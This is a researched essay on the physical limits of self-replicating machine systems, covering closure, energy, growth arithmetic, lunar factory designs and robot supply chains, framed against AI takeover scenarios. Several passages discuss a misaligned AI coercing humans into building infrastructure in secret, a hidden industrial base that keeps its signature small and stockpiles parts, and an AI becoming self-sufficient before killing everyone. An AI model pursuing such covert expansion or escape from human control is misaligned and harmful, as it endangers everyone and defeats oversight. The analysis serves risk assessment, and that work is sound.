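# Physical limits on self-replicating machines: energy, supply chains and hidden production

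## What self-replicating machines are and what the scenarios assume

A self-replicating machine makes a working copy of itself from raw materials and energy. Bacteria do this in hours, so nothing in physics forbids it, but no engineer has built an industrial machine that does it without human help. Von Neumann worked out the logic in the 1940s, and space engineers and nanotechnologists took up the idea in the 1980s. It now appears in arguments about artificial intelligence because some accounts of AI catastrophe assume that machines could build more machines too quickly or too secretly for anyone to stop them.

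A self-replicating machine system is a set of machines that can together produce a working copy of the whole set from raw materials and energy. The set is usually a more useful unit than the single machine, because no machine in it has to copy itself. This answers an old objection that an assembly line can make cars but no number of cars will ever make an assembly line, which Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) list among the common arguments against machine replication in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the proceedings of a NASA summer study. The set that must be copied includes the assembly line, the steelworks, the mines and the machine-tool shops as well as the cars. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, trace this answer to the mathematician John von Neumann, who noted that a self-reproducing system can consist of parts that do not reproduce themselves.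 Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that a single robot probably could not copy itself, but a large array of machines spread over many factories might.

### Von Neumann's constructor

Von Neumann described his replicating machine in lectures in 1948 and 1949. As Freitas and Merkle recount it, the machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts and has an arm and a memory tape. It picks up a part, tests whether the tape calls for it, throws it back if not, and tries again. It joins the right parts together one by one until it has built a duplicate of its body, still with a blank tape. Then it copies its tape onto the blank, and the last instruction switches the offspring on. Eight kinds of part might be enough, four for handling signals and four for mechanical work (a girder, a welder, a cutter and a muscle). The whole machine might need hundreds of thousands or millions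 of parts.

Von Neumann's machine uses the tape that describes it twice, first as instructions to carry out and then as data to copy. The tape therefore does not need to contain a description of itself, which would need its own description, and so on without end. The machine copies the tape without interpreting its contents, so a longer tape takes longer to copy, but the process is the same.

Von Neumann later produced a version that he could treat mathematically, on an endless checkerboard where each square is in one of 29 states. Freitas and Gilbreath set out the steps of the argument. The machine must be able to run any computation and to build any finite machine from a fixed list of part types, given an unlimited supply of each. Because the constructor is itself a finite machine made of those parts, it can build a copy of itself when given its own description. This settles the logical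 question but leaves the engineering question open, because von Neumann left energy out of his physical model (he planned to add a battery later, but died in 1957) and assumed that the machine's parts were already supplied.

A claim that a machine copies itself is empty until we know what its surroundings provide. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that needs only to insert a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. It "reproduces", but the feat is worthless. The standard term for the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a machine system can produce is closure. The fuse robot has almost none. A system with full closure would need only things like rock, air, water and sunlight. The NASA study made closure a central problem in its design for a lunar factory, which would grow from a seed, the first set of machines that builds the rest.

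### Software that copies itself

Computer programs also replicate, and it is easy to confuse this with physical replication. Von Neumann started research on both, which Sipper (2005) separates in a review of Freitas and Merkle's book. One line of research treats self-replication as pure information, and the other studies physical machinery that moves matter to make copies.

In *Import AI 467*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark describes a recent example of the informational kind, a prototype virus built by academic and industry researchers. The virus uses an AI model to break into computers, then runs the model on their graphics processors to work out how to infect more. Such a program can spread very quickly, but each copy needs an existing chip and draws on existing power supplies, so the number of suitable computers already built limits the number of copies.

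The limit would apply to far more capable software too. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) suggests that an AI population without humans might begin by shrinking its models, or making its code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Once those gains ran out, the population would have to mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips and build power plants. Self-copying software might help an AI get control of a seed, but copying software does not add any machines.

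### Growth rate and doubling time

When each machine helps to build further machines, the stock grows in proportion to its own size, which is what exponential growth means. The growth rate r is the fraction added per year, compounded continuously, so a stock that starts at N₀ reaches

N(t) = N₀ e^(rt)

after t years. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by r, because e raised to the power 0.693 is 2. A growth rate of 0.693 per year gives a doubling time of one year. A rate of 1 per year gives a little over eight months and a rate of 2 per year about four, which is the range that *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts on automated economies, reaches when it lets production methods adapt to free labour.

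A self-replicating seed of 100 tonnes grows to 102,400 tonnes of machinery after ten doublings (100 × 2¹⁰). This takes ten years if the doubling time is one year, and about fourteen months if it is six weeks. If a 100-tonne factory instead builds one new 100-tonne factory a year, and the new factories cannot build factories, there are eleven factories after ten years, weighing 1,100 tonnes in total.

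A seed ten times as large saves only 3.3 doublings. That is a head start of more than three years if the stock doubles yearly, or about three weeks if it doubles weekly.

The formula assumes a constant r, but r can rise or fall. Forethought points out that if better technology makes robots twice as easy to build, their growth rate doubles. Scarce ore, power or land would lower it, and every exponential process on a finite planet ends eventually. Economists also use a ceiling on r, called the maximum growth rate or the von Neumann growth rate (after the same von Neumann). It is the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output in making more of itself. Real economies grow far more slowly because people consume most of what they produce. To estimate the ceiling, researchers start from an input-output table, the official statistics showing how much each industry buys from every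 other industry to make its product, such as how much electricity, ore and machining goes into aluminium and how much aluminium goes into aircraft.

### The energy terms

A joule is roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one metre. A watt is a rate of one joule per second. An electric kettle uses two or three thousand watts while it is on. Electricity companies bill in kilowatt-hours, each of which is 3.6 million joules.

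Embodied energy is the energy used to make a kilogram of material or a finished product, starting from raw resources. It ties growth to power. Suppose, as a round figure for illustration, that machinery embodies 100 million joules per kilogram. A one-tonne machine then embodies 100 billion joules. To grow at rate r, a stock must spend energy on construction at the rate

construction power = embodied energy per kilogram × mass × r

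with r expressed per second. For one tonne doubling every year this comes to about 2.2 kilowatts, running day and night. If the stock doubles every month, it comes to 26 kilowatts. The 102,400 tonnes of the earlier example would need some 225 megawatts at the yearly pace and about 2.7 gigawatts at the monthly one, the output of two or three large nuclear reactors. All this is before the machines do anything other than copy themselves, and most of the energy ends up as heat. So fast growth costs power in direct proportion to its speed, unless the designers find ways to build with less embodied energy.

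The system must also build the energy sources that power it. Energy payback time is how long an energy source must run to produce the energy used to build it. A long payback time slows the whole system, however fast its assembly lines are.

Energy density is the energy a battery or fuel stores per kilogram or per litre, and it governs how long a mobile robot can work between charges. A kilogram of diesel stores dozens of times as much energy as a kilogram of lithium-ion battery, although an engine wastes a larger share of its energy than an electric motor does. Power density is the power delivered or collected per square metre of land or per cubic metre of machine. Midday sun delivers about 1,000 watts to a square metre facing it, and solar panels convert only part of that, so a solar-powered factory needs a lot of land. Power per cubic metre matters more for very small machines, because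 a dense mass of them working fast has to get rid of its heat.

### Three scenarios

In the open growth scenario, which researchers have worked out in most detail, governments and companies, or AI systems acting for them, automate the economy in full view. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, starts from an AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost. He argues that such an AI could also operate robots, and that once factories can manufacture their own workers, a labour shortage will no longer hold back physical production. He calculates from US production data that output could double roughly every year without new science. His calculation depends on the claim that existing kinds of mines, factories and power plants, with robots in place of people, can produce a second set of themselves in about a year, and that materials and energy can keep up. In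 what it presents as a rough research note, Forethought expects doubling times to fall eventually to days or weeks, which requires much smaller and faster machines than any industry has now.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* acknowledges that most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. If the faster growth estimates are right, however, a small lead could become a large one. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. The factories could be built openly, and people might still fail to stop them because each country fears that another will go ahead.

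The secret industrial base is much less developed in the literature. Cotra mentions in passing that AI systems might manipulate or coerce some humans into building the infrastructure they need, "perhaps in secret", and points to AI 2027, a fictional forecast in which a misaligned AI does so. A human group might also build such a base with an AI's help. Either way, secret growth is physically more demanding than open growth. The base must double quickly while keeping its signature small. A signature is any observable trace of production, such as heat, power use, buildings, traffic or purchases. The base must also reach high closure on a few sites, or else buy what it cannot make and leave a trail of orders. Today's industry is badly suited to this. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee observes that if production depends on a mine in Chile,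 somebody has to be at that mine. His point is about human labour, but robots would also have to be there, and they would be hard to hide in a mine that somebody else owns.

Microscopic replicators would shrink the whole self-replicating system to something like a bacterium. Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, warned in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that tough artificial "bacteria" might spread on the wind and destroy the biosphere within days, which he called "gray goo". Freitas and Merkle prefer the name "global ecophagy", the eating of the environment. By 2004 Drexler had changed his emphasis. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reports a paper in which he argued that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. This weakens the fear of an industrial accident, since manufacturers would have no reason to build replicators, but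 it does little to reduce the risk that a person or an AI would build them deliberately.

This scenario assumes that one tiny machine can find all its materials and energy in the open environment, copy itself within hours or days, shed the heat and keep spreading despite any resistance. Forethought suggests that copying could be fast because small objects have more surface area for their volume and so can take in materials faster for their weight. Bacteria show that some of this is possible, but they have not reduced the biosphere to dust in several billion years, and they do not show that a designed machine could do much better.

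### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems. She proposed her milestone in January 2026, during a dispute over whether existing models already counted as artificial general intelligence, because she wanted one whose definition people could not loosen. She defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems and machines that could maintain and expand themselves if all humans were gone. This includes the chips that the AIs run on, the industries that make and power those chips, and the robots that do the physical work. In the terms used above, it is a self-replicating machine system with full closure that also builds the computers that run its controlling software.

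The test concerns what exists in the world as well as what AI could do in principle. Cotra imagines AI systems clever enough to run every power plant, in a world where humans still do the building and repairs. If everyone died, the AIs might not get enough robots into service before the grid failed, so they would not yet be self-sufficient. She thinks AI self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, but Lee disputes this forecast.

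She ties self-sufficiency to extinction because an AI that killed everyone while it still needed people to mine ore, repair transformers and run chip plants would soon destroy itself. It would therefore have to become self-sufficient before it finished the killing. This argument depends on the AI wanting to survive and judging its own position correctly. An AI that was indifferent to its future, or that wrongly believed its robots could manage without people, could kill everyone without being self-sufficient. So could people who used AI to make a weapon. The requirement seems sound for an AI with long-term goals, the kind most takeover scenarios describe.

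This requirement applies only to extinction. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while humans still did key physical jobs. She therefore also wants to track a weaker measure, the number of people an AI population needs to keep going. In Cotra and Lee, she guesses that this number is in the tens of millions today. If it fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could do the work.

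## Whether a machine system can make all its own parts

Self-sufficient AI would need full closure, and a secret industrial base would need to come close to it. A 1980 NASA study set out to design a system that would import no materials or parts, because it was meant for the Moon, where every import requires a rocket launch.

### The lunar factory

The factory would grow from a 100-tonne seed that lands, unpacks itself and spreads into a disc 120 metres across. Robots pave the ground with basalt slabs, which they cast from lunar soil melted with focused sunlight. Others, built like front loaders, dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the edge and carry it to the chemical processing sector. There, hydrofluoric acid and other reagents break it down into metals, oxygen and other useful elements. The fabrication sector casts these materials in moulds, trims the castings with lasers and makes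 electronics. The assembly sector joins the parts into machines, which mobile robots install at the rim. A roof of solar cells covers the disc, and a partly buried computer controls the factory.

Freitas and Gilbreath list wide ranges for the mass and power demand of most of these. The chemical sector might weigh 15 to 76 tonnes, and the whole seed 63 to 146 tonnes. Power demand is between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts, with 1.7 as the nominal figure. If the factory ran at 1.7 megawatts for a year to build 100 tonnes, it would use about 540 million joules per kilogram, more than five times the round figure of 100 million used earlier.

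The team chose 100 tonnes partly because NASA could foresee landing that much (roughly four Apollo payloads) and partly because some of the equipment could not be made much smaller. The smallest practical acid plant, for instance, weighs about a tonne, and the design needs two. The replication time is a target rather than a prediction, because the team assumed that the seed would build its own weight in one working year and then estimated the machinery needed. The study's growth table allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle through the two-week lunar night.

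If each factory builds its own copy, there are 512 factories after ten working years, with the first year spent unpacking. The team also gives a figure of about 12,400 for the case in which all the factories work together on one new factory at a time. By the end, they would be finishing a new factory every three-quarters of an hour, which is hard to believe for machines that have to dig, smelt, cast and assemble.

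The study distinguishes closure of matter, energy and information. A factory has the first if it can make all its own materials and parts, the second if it can power the work, and the third if it can direct the work without outside help. Freitas and Merkle record that the team aimed at 100 per cent for matter and energy but did not insist on it for information, so people on Earth could have kept some of the control. (The study's report also mentions closure of 90 to 96 per cent, but that figure comes from earlier work on factories that made other products and did not copy themselves.)

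Scenarios of AI catastrophe assume closure of information, because they start with an AI that can run a factory. Even in 1980, the team estimated that the full description of the seed would take only 272 billion bits, which now fits on a cheap memory card. Closure of matter is harder to achieve.

### Every part, enough parts, soon enough

For any design, Freitas and Gilbreath ask whether the system can make every part it contains, whether it can make enough of each, and whether it can make them fast enough.

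The trouble with making every part is that each part needs tools, and the tools have parts of their own. A gear needs a gear cutter, the cutter needs hard steel, the steel needs a furnace, and the furnace needs a lining that survives the heat. Suppose that a design starts with N kinds of part, and that making each kind calls on average for k kinds not yet on the list. The full list then comes to

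N + Nk + Nk² + … = N / (1 − k)

kinds if k is below 1, and never ends if k is 1 or more. With 10,000 kinds to begin with, it ends at 20,000 if k is 0.5 and at 200,000 if k is 0.95.

There are good reasons to think the list ends. Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro pointed out in 1980, as Freitas and Gilbreath report, that all existing machines together contain a finite number of kinds of part, and that one machine can often make several kinds. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a computer-controlled line at Ingersoll-Rand where six machine tools could make about 500 different parts. The factories of the United States, together, can evidently build more factories.

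But a finite list can still be enormous. Freitas and Merkle cite Ford's River Rouge works near Detroit as a case of nearly complete closure for cars. The works covered 1,100 acres and made its own iron, steel, glass, tyres and engines from ore, coal and rubber. To copy itself, it would also have had to make its own blast furnaces, presses and railway. Freitas and Gilbreath admit that nobody knows the smallest size at which a machine economy could support itself, and the national example gives only a very generous upper limit.

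To make enough of each part, a factory first needs enough of each chemical element. The study measures this by an extraction ratio, the kilograms of soil that the factory must process to get the amount of an element that goes into one kilogram of machinery. For an element n,

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

where Oₙ is the element's share of the machinery by weight, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction that the plant manages to extract. The study's table of lunar soil gives 14.4 parts per million of copper and 6.8 per cent of aluminium. If copper wire made up 1 per cent of the machinery, and the plant extracted 93 per cent of the copper, it would have to process about 750 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machine. For the same weight of aluminium wire, 160 grams of soil would do. The lunar factory makes aluminium wire, with spun basalt for insulation.

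When a factory extracts all its elements in turn from the same soil, the hardest element to obtain determines how much soil it must process per kilogram of machinery. A factory using the mix of 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s would need 2,984 kilograms. The team reduced its own design to 18 elements, which cut the figure to 45 kilograms, or 4,500 tonnes of soil for each 100-tonne copy. The team calculated 100 per cent closure at that ratio.

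This calculation shows that the ground holds enough of every element, but not that the factory can turn those elements into ball bearings and chips. The team also assumed that 93 per cent of every element could be extracted, even those present only in traces, for which a real plant would probably do much worse. On Earth, ores concentrate the scarce elements, but the ores of copper, iron and tungsten are seldom found together. A base confined to one site would face much the same choice as the lunar designers, between using few elements and digging a great deal.

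Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, measures a machine's speed by the time it takes to produce its own weight in product, and puts this at a few days for most industrial machines. Copying a whole factory takes longer, because the machine tools have to make the rest of the factory as well as themselves. If they are a share s of the factory's weight and take τ days to produce their own weight, they need τ/s days to produce the whole factory. Tools that take five days and make up 5 per cent of the weight would need 100 days, not counting assembly. A shortage of any one part also holds up every machine that contains it.

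### The last few per cent

Suppose that a 100-tonne seed can make 96 per cent of its own weight. The first copy then needs 4 tonnes of imports. Engineers call such imports "vitamin parts", after the vitamins that our bodies need but cannot make. After ten doublings there are 1,024 units, 1,023 of them new, and the imports add up to 4 × 1,023 = 4,092 tonnes. Half of this goes into the last doubling alone. In general, a seed of mass M with closure c needs

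total imports = (1 − c) × M × (2ⁿ − 1)

over n doublings, plus whatever it uses to replace worn parts.

| Closure by weight | Imports for the first copy of a 100-tonne seed | Imports over ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 10,230 tonnes |
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 4,092 tonnes |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 1,023 tonnes |
| 99.9% | 0.1 tonnes | 102 tonnes |

Friedman, an engineer whom Freitas and Merkle quote, notes that 96 per cent closure cuts the weight to be shipped to the Moon by a factor of 25. But if imports cannot exceed a fixed amount F per year, a system with closure c can build at most F / (1 − c) of machinery a year, however large it becomes. With 40 tonnes of imports a year and 96 per cent closure, the limit is 1,000 tonnes a year. A stock that had been doubling yearly would hit this limit at about 1,000 tonnes, little more than three doublings from the seed, and would then grow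 linearly by 1,000 tonnes a year.

Anyone who controls the imports can therefore end the exponential growth by capping them, or cut them off and stop growth entirely once the stockpile runs out. A large stockpile would delay this only briefly, because each doubling uses slightly more imports than all the earlier ones combined.

In the lunar study, even with all 84 elements, 90 per cent closure takes no more than 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery, so nearly all the digging is for the last tenth. Freitas and Gilbreath concluded that it might well be cheaper to stop at 90 or 95 per cent and import the rest. Measuring closure by weight can also be misleading, because a system could make 99.9 per cent of a robot and still lack the few grams of chips the robot needs to work.

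### Importing the electronics at first

Friedman ranks microelectronics first among vitamin parts because making a few ounces of chips takes many tonnes of equipment. The NASA team wanted to make chips on the Moon from the beginning. The summary table in its report lists 3 tonnes for electronics fabrication, while Freitas and Merkle quote 7 tonnes and 20 kilowatts from an appendix to the same report. Both tonnages look tiny compared with a modern chip factory.

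*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) leaves making computer chips until later. Its first set of lunar equipment weighs 7.7 tonnes and contains five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers, a power station and three humanoid robots that people on Earth operate remotely. The electronics weigh about 390 kilograms, so a system that could make everything else would have about 95 per cent closure by weight.

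In the process Metzger and colleagues describe, the first set of machines cannot copy itself. It builds cruder machines from poor alloys, which weigh 2.5 times as much for the same job and use finished electronics boxes shipped from Earth. Later machines add plastics, rubber and simple electrical components. The third generation makes its own circuit boards and 90 per cent of its electronics, but still imports the chips. The fourth builds dust-free laboratories and lithography machines (which print circuit patterns onto silicon), though the lithography machines still contain imported chips. The fifth makes chips, and the sixth makes everything. Metzger and colleagues compare the process to starting with the machinery of the 1700s and working back up to the present in a few decades.

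In one model, a lunar industry reaches full closure, meaning it can make all its own parts, in about 20 years with as little as 12 tonnes landed on the Moon. The 12-tonne version runs at half speed until it reaches full closure and ends with 156 tonnes of machinery and 60 robots. If the industry instead grows as fast as it can from the start, it needs 41 tonnes from Earth and ends with up to 40,000 tonnes of machinery and 100,000 robots. In further runs, where the industry never becomes able to make chips, its imports grow exponentially along with the rest of the industry.

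Metzger and colleagues used a spreadsheet model and entered the percentages of electronics the industry would make itself as targets. The model therefore shows how little the industry would import if it met those targets on schedule, but not whether a small, crude industry could meet them. They assume that within a couple of decades robots will be able to build lithography machines as easily as people do, but people rely on a very large network of suppliers to build them.

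The results also depend heavily on how fast the printers work. The main case assumes that each printer produces half a kilogram an hour, while commercial printers of the time managed 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms. At those speeds one generation could take as long as ten years to build the next, so Metzger and colleagues propose printing moulds and casting most parts in metal. The industry also ends up less than a tenth the size if solar power is available 40 per cent of the time instead of 70.

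Even so, the basic idea is sound, and it weakens any argument that self-replication must wait for a seed that can make its own chips. A builder on Earth could follow the same plan more easily by buying chips on the open market while the stock of machines was small. But the builder would depend on suppliers, and leave records with them, until the local chips worked.

### Simpler materials and parts

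Ellery, in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), tries to reach full closure by making the machines simpler. He drops chips altogether, noting that a chip factory costs around ten billion and uses some thirty physical and chemical processes. His lunar machines consist mostly of iron alloys: one for structures, one with tungsten for cutting tools, and one with silicon for motor cores. Much of the rest is glass and ceramics. Because carbon is scarce on the Moon, he saves plastic for electrical insulation and uses silicones to make the carbon go further.

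Ellery thinks the electric motor is the key part. Lathes, drills, pumps, excavators and 3D printers are all arrangements of motors, so in his view a printer that could print a complete motor, with its sensors and controls, could make almost any machine. This claim seems too strong, since machines also need bearings and accurate surfaces. Ellery himself says that other machine tools would still be needed, and that grinding accurate mirrors for the solar furnace would be a major challenge.

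The simpler parts perform much worse. Vacuum tubes replace transistors, each with a filament that heats its cathode to between 800 and 1,200°C. The wartime Colossus computer used 2,400 of them, whereas a modern processor has billions of transistors. To work within this limit, Ellery uses small analogue circuits that imitate nerve cells. A circuit of two such cells steered a desktop robot around obstacles, though he had not yet printed such a circuit. Controllers like these might run a digger, but they could not run anything like a current AI model. Ellery's system comes closer to full closure because it does without modern computers, so an AI that used it to replace human industry would still need someone to make its chips.

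The system's power supply and motors would also perform worse than ordinary ones. The solar cells that Ellery thinks it could make would convert 1 to 5 per cent of sunlight. He prefers to use concentrated solar heat to drive a current through vacuum tubes, which might reach 10 per cent. Ordinary panels on Earth manage 20 per cent or more, so his machines would need at least twice the collecting area for the same power. His motors use coils instead of permanent magnets because lunar soil has too little of the rare earths. He suggests winding the coils from Kovar, an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt. Kovar has nearly thirty times the electrical resistance of copper, although Ellery describes it as a good conductor, so the motors would need far thicker wire or would run much hotter.

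Simplifying parts helps a system make all of them, but it slows production because the simpler parts are heavier and less efficient. If machines weigh 2.5 times as much, as in the early stages of Metzger's plan, the same printers need 2.5 times as long to produce a set.

Ellery would deliberately leave one gap in closure. His process for making silicones needs chlorine, and his process for growing quartz needs sodium. Both elements are scarce on the Moon, so he would supply them from Earth as common salt and could halt replication by withholding it. The plant recycles the salt, so a colony could keep running on what it had but could not expand indefinitely. Salt would not limit replication on Earth, where the oceans supply it, so a designer there would have to choose another ingredient.

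### What engineers have built

Freitas and Gilbreath set out a series of milestones. The first is a system that can copy itself when people supply it with parts and subassemblies. A later system can copy itself from feedstock, such as metal bars, and the last can do so from raw materials alone.

Laboratory machines have passed the first milestone, at least for very simple systems. Freitas and Zachary cite three examples from 1958 and 1959, among them Lionel Penrose's blocks, which hook together into copies of a starting pair when someone shakes them in a tray. In 2005 Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University demonstrated a robot of four motorised cubes that built another four-cube robot in about two and a half minutes. The experimenters supplied the cubes complete with motors and electronics, and placed them where the robot could find them. In 2025 Lipson's group, by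 then at Columbia University, reported bar-shaped modules that crawl, join up by magnets and absorb further bars to form larger robots. These robots grow more than they copy themselves, and each bar came with its motors, battery and controls already inside. Such experiments show that machines can do the assembly, but people made every module, so closure of matter is close to zero.

The RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, prints its own plastic parts from plastic stock. Ellery notes that people still have to supply other parts, including the metal rods, fasteners, motors, sensors and all the electronics. The printer also cannot assemble itself.

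Ellery's group has tried to print the motor. Its first version used wires that shorten when heated, but the printed plastic parts rubbed against each other too much to work well. A second version, in aluminium and steel, turned with good force but only about once a second. The group then tried a conventional motor, whose core is a stack of thin steel sheets with insulation between them to block stray currents. It printed the steel layers on a commercial laser machine, but had to join them with small struts, which give the stray currents a path. Making the copper and plastic parts was no easier, because the group still had to put the wire onto a bobbin in a separate step.

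Factories come closest to the relevant scale. In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc announced a plant where robots would make other robots, with 100 supervisors and a first-year output worth about $70 million. This extended automation to making automated machines, but robots are only one of the things such a factory would have to make to copy itself.

Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, describes self-replication as a near-term capability. Shubov wrote in 2021 that nobody had built a self-replicating factory and that one might need technology still centuries away. He proposed instead a factory that imports its most complicated machines and whose team of human operators grows with it. The experiments described here support Shubov's caution more than Ellery's view, because the machines that assemble whole copies start from finished modules,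 and those that start from plain stock make only some of their parts.

Slow progress since 1980 is a poor guide to what capable AI could do. Shubov guesses that designing the system for shaping and assembling parts might take hundreds of thousands of expert-years. AI could do much of the theoretical work quickly, but the experiments would still need equipment, materials and time.

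## Chips, magnets, motors and know-how: the hardest parts of the supply chain

A builder on Earth who followed Metzger's plan would buy the difficult parts at first and learn to make them later. Humanoid robots are a good example of a machine that needs such parts. They could take over human jobs in existing mines and factories without changes to the sites, and companies have recently started making them in quantity. *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, puts Chinese output in 2025 at 12,800 humanoids, about 90 per cent of the world total.

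Output of humanoid robots rose steeply in 2026. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that the research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipped worldwide in the first nine months. The exact number is unknown, and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists counts for the first half of the year ranging from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone.

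Few of these robots do useful factory work. According to Vedomosti, shops, amusement parks and public transport drove the growth, while factories and warehouses are still mostly experimenting with them. MERICS quotes the founder of UBTech, a leading maker, as saying humanoids in Chinese factories are half as efficient as people. China also made 556,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2025, but most of those are arms fixed in one place to do one job.

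The parts of a humanoid robot cost between $30,000 and $150,000, according to *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, by the consultancy McKinsey. Actuators, which move the joints, account for 40 to 60 per cent of this, sensors for 10 to 20 per cent, computing for 10 to 15 per cent, and the frame and the battery for 5 to 10 per cent each. Each actuator combines a motor with gears or a screw. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and 50 more in its hands.

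Motors and batteries are easy to source because the electric car industry already makes both in enormous numbers. CATL in China, LG and Samsung in South Korea and Panasonic in Japan all sell suitable battery cells. McKinsey expects more trouble with magnets, precision gears and screws, and force sensors.

### Magnets

A humanoid robot typically contains 3.5 to 4 kilograms of rare-earth magnets, according to industry estimates reported by Argus Media. The magnets are an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron, often with dysprosium or terbium added to keep them magnetic when hot. Ordinary ferrite magnets store about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so a motor that uses them has to be bigger and heavier.

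China mined 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, refined 91 per cent and made 94 per cent of the finished magnets, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). In 2005 it made only about half of the magnets. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* shows that few other robot parts come so largely from one country.

| Part | China | Next largest producers |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent magnets in motors | 90% | Japan 3%, United States 3% |
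| Precision bearings | 40% | Japan 25%, Germany 20% |
| Encoders and position sensors | 40% | Japan 30%, Germany 15% |
| Driver boards and power electronics | 30% | Japan 20%, South Korea 15% |

In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply for two months, and the IEA reports that some carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere cut production or temporarily closed plants. Elon Musk said the magnet shortage had also delayed Tesla's Optimus robot. Exports recovered once China granted licences, but magnets made outside China still cost considerably more.

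China announced much broader controls in October 2025, then suspended them for a year after a summit with the United States. In November 2026 it extended the pause, but only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The pause does not cover the April rules, so exporters still need a licence for each sale of dysprosium or terbium, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Such licences can severely restrict supply abroad. Yttrium, another of the seven, costs about 125 times as much in Europe as in China, according to figures in UA.News' *China extends pause on rare-earth export restrictions*.

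Other countries have the ore and could afford the plants. The IEA estimates that meeting demand outside China would cost about $60 billion over ten years, which is small given how much manufacturing depends on the industry. Equipment and experience are harder to get. Very few firms outside China make the specialised machinery, and delivery can take several years. For one process that improves the best magnets, IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) finds only one equipment supplier outside China, whose machines reportedly cost more than ten times the Chinese price. Once the machines are installed, a plant can still spend a long time adjusting its process before customers accept the magnets.

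The shortage would affect a small machine economy much less than a large one. If each robot needs 4 kilograms of magnets, a thousand robots need 4 tonnes, which would fit on one lorry, and a million need 4,000 tonnes. By 2035, the metal and magnet plants announced so far outside China could produce about 18,000 tonnes a year, measured by rare-earth content. Rare earths make up roughly 30 per cent of a magnet's weight, so that is enough for about 60,000 tonnes of magnets, or 15 million robots a year if cars and wind turbines got none. A secret builder could therefore stockpile enough magnets to start with, and they would become a serious limit only once the economy was too big to hide.

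### Gears, screws, sensors and computers

A motor spins fast but with little force, while a robot's elbow has to move slowly and forcefully, so many humanoid joints use a harmonic drive, a compact gearbox in which a thin steel cup flexes as it turns. Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems has half of this market and Chinese makers have 42 per cent, at much lower cost, according to a supply-chain guide from Humanoid.guide (2026). Legs and other heavily loaded joints may instead use planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a straight push. Only a few specialists, such as Sweden's SKF, make them, and McKinsey considers the risk of a shortage even greater for these screws than for gears. China also depends on foreign suppliers for some of the best screws. MERICS reports that Schaeffler of Germany and THK and NSK of Japan supply 90 per cent of the special ball screws that robots use for precise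 positioning.

McKinsey says lead times for roller screws are long but gives no figure. Binder estimates that lead times for industrial equipment in general range from weeks for standard machines to more than a year for specialised ones. A new gear line needs its own tools and measuring equipment, and each customer then tests the product at length.

But part of the scarcity is commercial. Suppliers will not build large plants for robot parts until they see steady orders, and robot makers cannot promise those orders while their robots cost so much. An AI-run economy that was certain of its own demand would not have this problem, though it would still have to wait for the grinding machines.

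A handful of firms, including ATI Industrial Automation in the United States and OnRobot in Denmark, make sensors that measure force and twist along three axes. Each sensor needs careful calibration, which the makers have only partly automated. Touch sensors for robot hands come mostly from start-ups, and no design has become standard.

Most humanoid makers buy ready-made computing modules, usually from Nvidia's Jetson range. MERICS lists Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech, three of China's largest humanoid makers, among the first to receive the newest Jetson module. China makes nearly all the world's humanoids, but many of them run on a chip designed in California and made in Taiwan. American robot makers, in turn, depend on Chinese magnets. No country today has a complete domestic supply chain for humanoids, so an AI that controlled only one country's industry would lack some of what it needed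 to build them.

### From quartz to chip

Chip-making starts with quartz, which is silicon and oxygen. An arc furnace heats it with carbon to around 2,000°C, which removes the oxygen and leaves silicon about 99 per cent pure. A chemical plant turns this into a liquid, distils it repeatedly, and converts it back into solid silicon with less than one foreign atom per billion. Another plant melts the silicon in a crucible, slowly pulls out a single crystal as wide as a dinner plate, and saws it into wafers. The crucible must also be extremely pure, and most of the quartz for crucibles comes from mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina.

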